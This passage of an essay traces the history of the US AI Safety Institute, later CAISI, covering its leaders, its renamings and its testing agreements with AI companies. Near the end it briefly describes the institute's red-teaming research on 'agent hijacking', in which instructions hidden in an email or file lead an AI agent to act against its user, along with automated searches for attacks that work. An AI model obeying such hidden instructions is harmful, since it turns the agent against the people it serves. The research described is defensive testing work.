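The Commerce Department created the US institute at President Joe Biden's direction. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House, became its director. Elham Tabassi, a longtime NIST scientist, became chief technology officer. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, announced five more leaders. Werner (2024), in *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute*, gives their jobs:

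- **Paul Christiano**, head of AI safety, led the testing of advanced models, especially for national security risks.
- **Adam Russell**, chief vision officer, worked on long-term strategy.
- **Mara Campbell**, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, ran daily operations.
- **Rob Reich**, senior adviser, dealt with civil society and public concerns.
- **Mark Latonero**, head of international engagement, worked with other countries.

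This team had the range of experience that Higgins and Gulati found useful. Kelly knew the White House, Tabassi knew NIST, and Christiano was well known to AI safety researchers. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its later behaviour. He had also started the project that became METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

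In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much AI safety research. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Christiano was also known for estimating a 50 percent chance that AI development would end in "doom".

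VentureBeat attributed the story to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it didn't name and who may not have worked at NIST. A month later, the technology site Ars Technica mentioned rumours that NIST staff opposed the appointment. But its article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, cites VentureBeat's two sources, so it isn't independent confirmation. It is reasonable to believe that some people objected, but there is no good basis for saying how many did, or that anyone carried out the threat.

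The report, if accurate, fits Carpenter and Krause's account well. The British taskforce had put Christiano on its advisory board the year before, when his standing among AI researchers was an advantage. NIST staff had a different reputation to protect. Companies use the agency's measurements because they regard it as neutral, and an unusual belief about the future could look like a threat to that neutrality even if it never affected a test.

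### Layoffs and a new name

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. That month Fortune (2025) reported that government layoffs might be fatal to the institute because most of its staff were still on probation. US agencies can dismiss recently hired employees more easily than established ones, which normally lets managers correct a hiring mistake. But in a new office, nearly everyone is on probation at once. Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees, including 60 on probation, and 40 of those 60 work in a new unit of 50. If the agency dismissed everyone on probation, it would lose 6 percent of its staff, while the new unit would lose 80 percent.

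This is a form of the liability of newness, and having a parent department makes it worse. Fortune described a danger but did not report how many people were dismissed. The institute survived, but it is unclear how many of its first technical staff stayed.

At the end of May, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the administration was considering a name that kept the word "Safety". One of Axios' two sources had seen an early draft of a press release that gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

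His announcement complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. A week earlier he had described the institute's purpose more warmly. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he told an awards ceremony that people want somewhere to ask whether anyone has checked a model and whether it is safe. He added that the government would not regulate models. Both remarks are consistent with voluntary testing, but someone who heard only one might form quite a different view of the institute.

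Observers also disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for an advocacy group, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. In a February 2026 update, Werner said the focus had moved from reducing risks to competitiveness, standards and national security.

The removal of "Safety" from the US institute's name probably reflects what American and British politicians wanted to emphasize in 2025 more than the reputation or actions of early leaders such as Christiano and Kelly. The British government had dropped the same word from its own institute's name four months earlier, and that institute had different staff. Trump had also reversed much of Biden's AI policy.

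### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but then gave the job to Chris Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had already started. Mitchell (2026), in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, says he was still being onboarded. The article first said he would leave CAISI, which the Daily Signal later corrected. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* counts Burns as a director who resigned, based on a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign. Both accounts could be roughly right if he had accepted the job and begun the paperwork but had not taken charge.

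The reason for Burns's removal is also uncertain. The Post reported that the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, but the department didn't confirm this. The timing makes the report plausible, since Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". But Mitchell also cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time, so part of the government apparently valued the company's technical ability even though another part distrusted its intentions.

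An official might also have worried that Burns would be testing his former employer's models. This ordinary conflict-of-interest concern has partial remedies. Ian Hogarth could sell his Anthropic shares when he joined the British taskforce, and an agency can keep a director out of decisions about one company. But if the objection was to Burns's past employment itself, he could have done nothing about it.

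Fall had a very different background. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he had worked at the Office of Naval Research, run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He had also served in Trump's first administration and was advising the deputy secretary of commerce. This record would reassure politicians more than it would attract researchers from AI companies.

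On 20 July 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months in the job and gave no reason. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes a Commerce official saying the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had simply called him CAISI's next director, so either it left out that the job was temporary or the explanation came later.

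NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI. Only two weeks earlier, NIST (2026) had announced his arrival from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering. Axios reported that the department expected to name a new CAISI director "in the coming weeks". On 4 September, ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a bulletin from the American standards association, said Raman was still leading both NIST and CAISI. The center's web page listed no director in late November, and there was no sign of a permanent appointment.

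Anyone offered a post like this should find out who still has to approve it before resigning from their current job. The officials making the offer should find this out too. A candidate's CV lists their former employers, so it is better to raise any political objection before choosing the candidate than during onboarding.

### What survived the founding staff

The mission lists from different years make it possible to compare the institute under different leaders.

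| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then a second new name |
| Parent body | NIST | NIST |
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | Chris Fall, then Arvind Raman (acting) |
| Testing for national security risks | Yes | Yes |
| Public and civil-society concerns | A senior adviser dealt with them | Not in the list of main tasks |
| International work | Cooperation on AI safety | Opposing foreign rules it considers burdensome and promoting US standards |
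| Companies with testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |

Werner and MacKenzie were both partly right, because the technical work continued while the administration changed much of what surrounded it. Under its June 2025 mission, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The center was also to look for foreign influence in other countries' AI systems. According to SSTI, which reports on technology policy, CAISI was to write guidelines with the rest of NIST and make voluntary agreements with developers.

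The second change of name shows that a name may reveal little about the work. In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By the end of that month NIST had updated its general web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). By late November NIST's page on CAISI was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tasks on that page are almost the same as those from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

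### Why companies still cooperate

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to important new models before and after their release. CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, more than a year after Kelly had left and during Fall's short time as director.

xAI is the clearest problem for the idea that companies cooperate because they respect the institute's first staff. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had agreed to help the institute with guidelines and standards in early 2024, while xAI had not. If Christiano's reputation was the main attraction, xAI should have been more likely to join while he was leading the tests.

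Companies have better reasons of their own to work with CAISI. According to a presentation NIST (2026) gave to its advisory committee in March, the agreements give CAISI early access to models and permission to attack their safeguards, which a company's terms of service would normally forbid. CAISI shares its results with the company in confidence, so the company can fix faults before anyone else finds them. It can also bring in specialists from the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, who have knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies cannot easily hire.

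Companies also gain politically from these agreements. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. A company that already has an agreement can comply with little extra work, and widespread voluntary testing weakens the case for compulsory testing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, but Financial Express still listed the company among CAISI's partners in July. A company that keeps working with an agency during a dispute with its parent department presumably benefits from the work.

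The first staff may still deserve credit for the original agreements. They could also have had a longer influence through the chain reaction that Stuart and colleagues describe, if two leading companies' participation made it easier for the others to join. The best evidence of a founder effect would be unusual terms that the first team negotiated and the 2026 agreements copied, since company interest could explain why xAI signed an agreement but not its particular wording.

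### What the early staff may have left behind

Some of the other practices that survived came from NIST. CAISI publishes draft guidelines, invites public comment on them and works with a consortium of more than 290 organizations. NIST also writes voluntary standards in other fields, so a different first team would probably have worked much the same way. National security officials would probably have wanted tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks whoever the first staff were, as at UK AISI.

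Two pieces of work are better candidates. One is TRAINS, a taskforce of several federal agencies that tests AI models for national security risks. The institute set it up in November 2024, during its founding period under its first director, Kelly. NIST's March 2026 presentation, given after Kelly had left, shows CAISI still leading the taskforce, with members from the departments of homeland security, energy and war, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. But any testing office without its own weapons experts would have to borrow them, so another team might well have created something similar.

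The other is research on "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and so gets the agent to do something its user never asked for. The institute published its first experiments on this in January 2025, days before the change of administration. The team had built simulated office programs for agents to work in and filled them with thousands of realistic files. The team later published improved code for other testers to use. By March 2026 CAISI had also built a system that searches automatically for attacks that work, and was using it to compare American and Chinese models.

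This work has a known starting date and has continued through the institute's change of name and several changes of director. Its purpose has shifted, and comparing American and Chinese models now serves the new administration's interest in competition with China. One might expect an early habit in a government office to develop this way, because the staff keep the method while politicians decide what to use it for.

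This is still not clear evidence of a founder effect. The researchers who began the work may have stayed and continued it themselves. Agent hijacking is also an obvious security problem, and NIST's large cybersecurity staff might have taken it up anyway. The case is stronger if people hired after 2025 now run the tests and have kept choices that the first team could easily have made differently, such as building a simulated office from scratch.

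On balance, the parent agency and companies' interests explain more of what survived than the first staff do. As the biotechnology research would predict, the staff's personal reputations seem to have mattered most in the first year, when the institute had no results to show.

Reputation could have a longer effect on recruitment. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how to hire talented AI researchers faster, so the prestige of the 2024 team had evidently not solved that problem. A month later the Commerce Department chose a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, then replaced him. Nobody has measured whether this put off other candidates, but it gives a researcher at Anthropic who is thinking of applying a reason to doubt that technical ability will be enough. That doubt could remain even under a director who would be glad to hire them.
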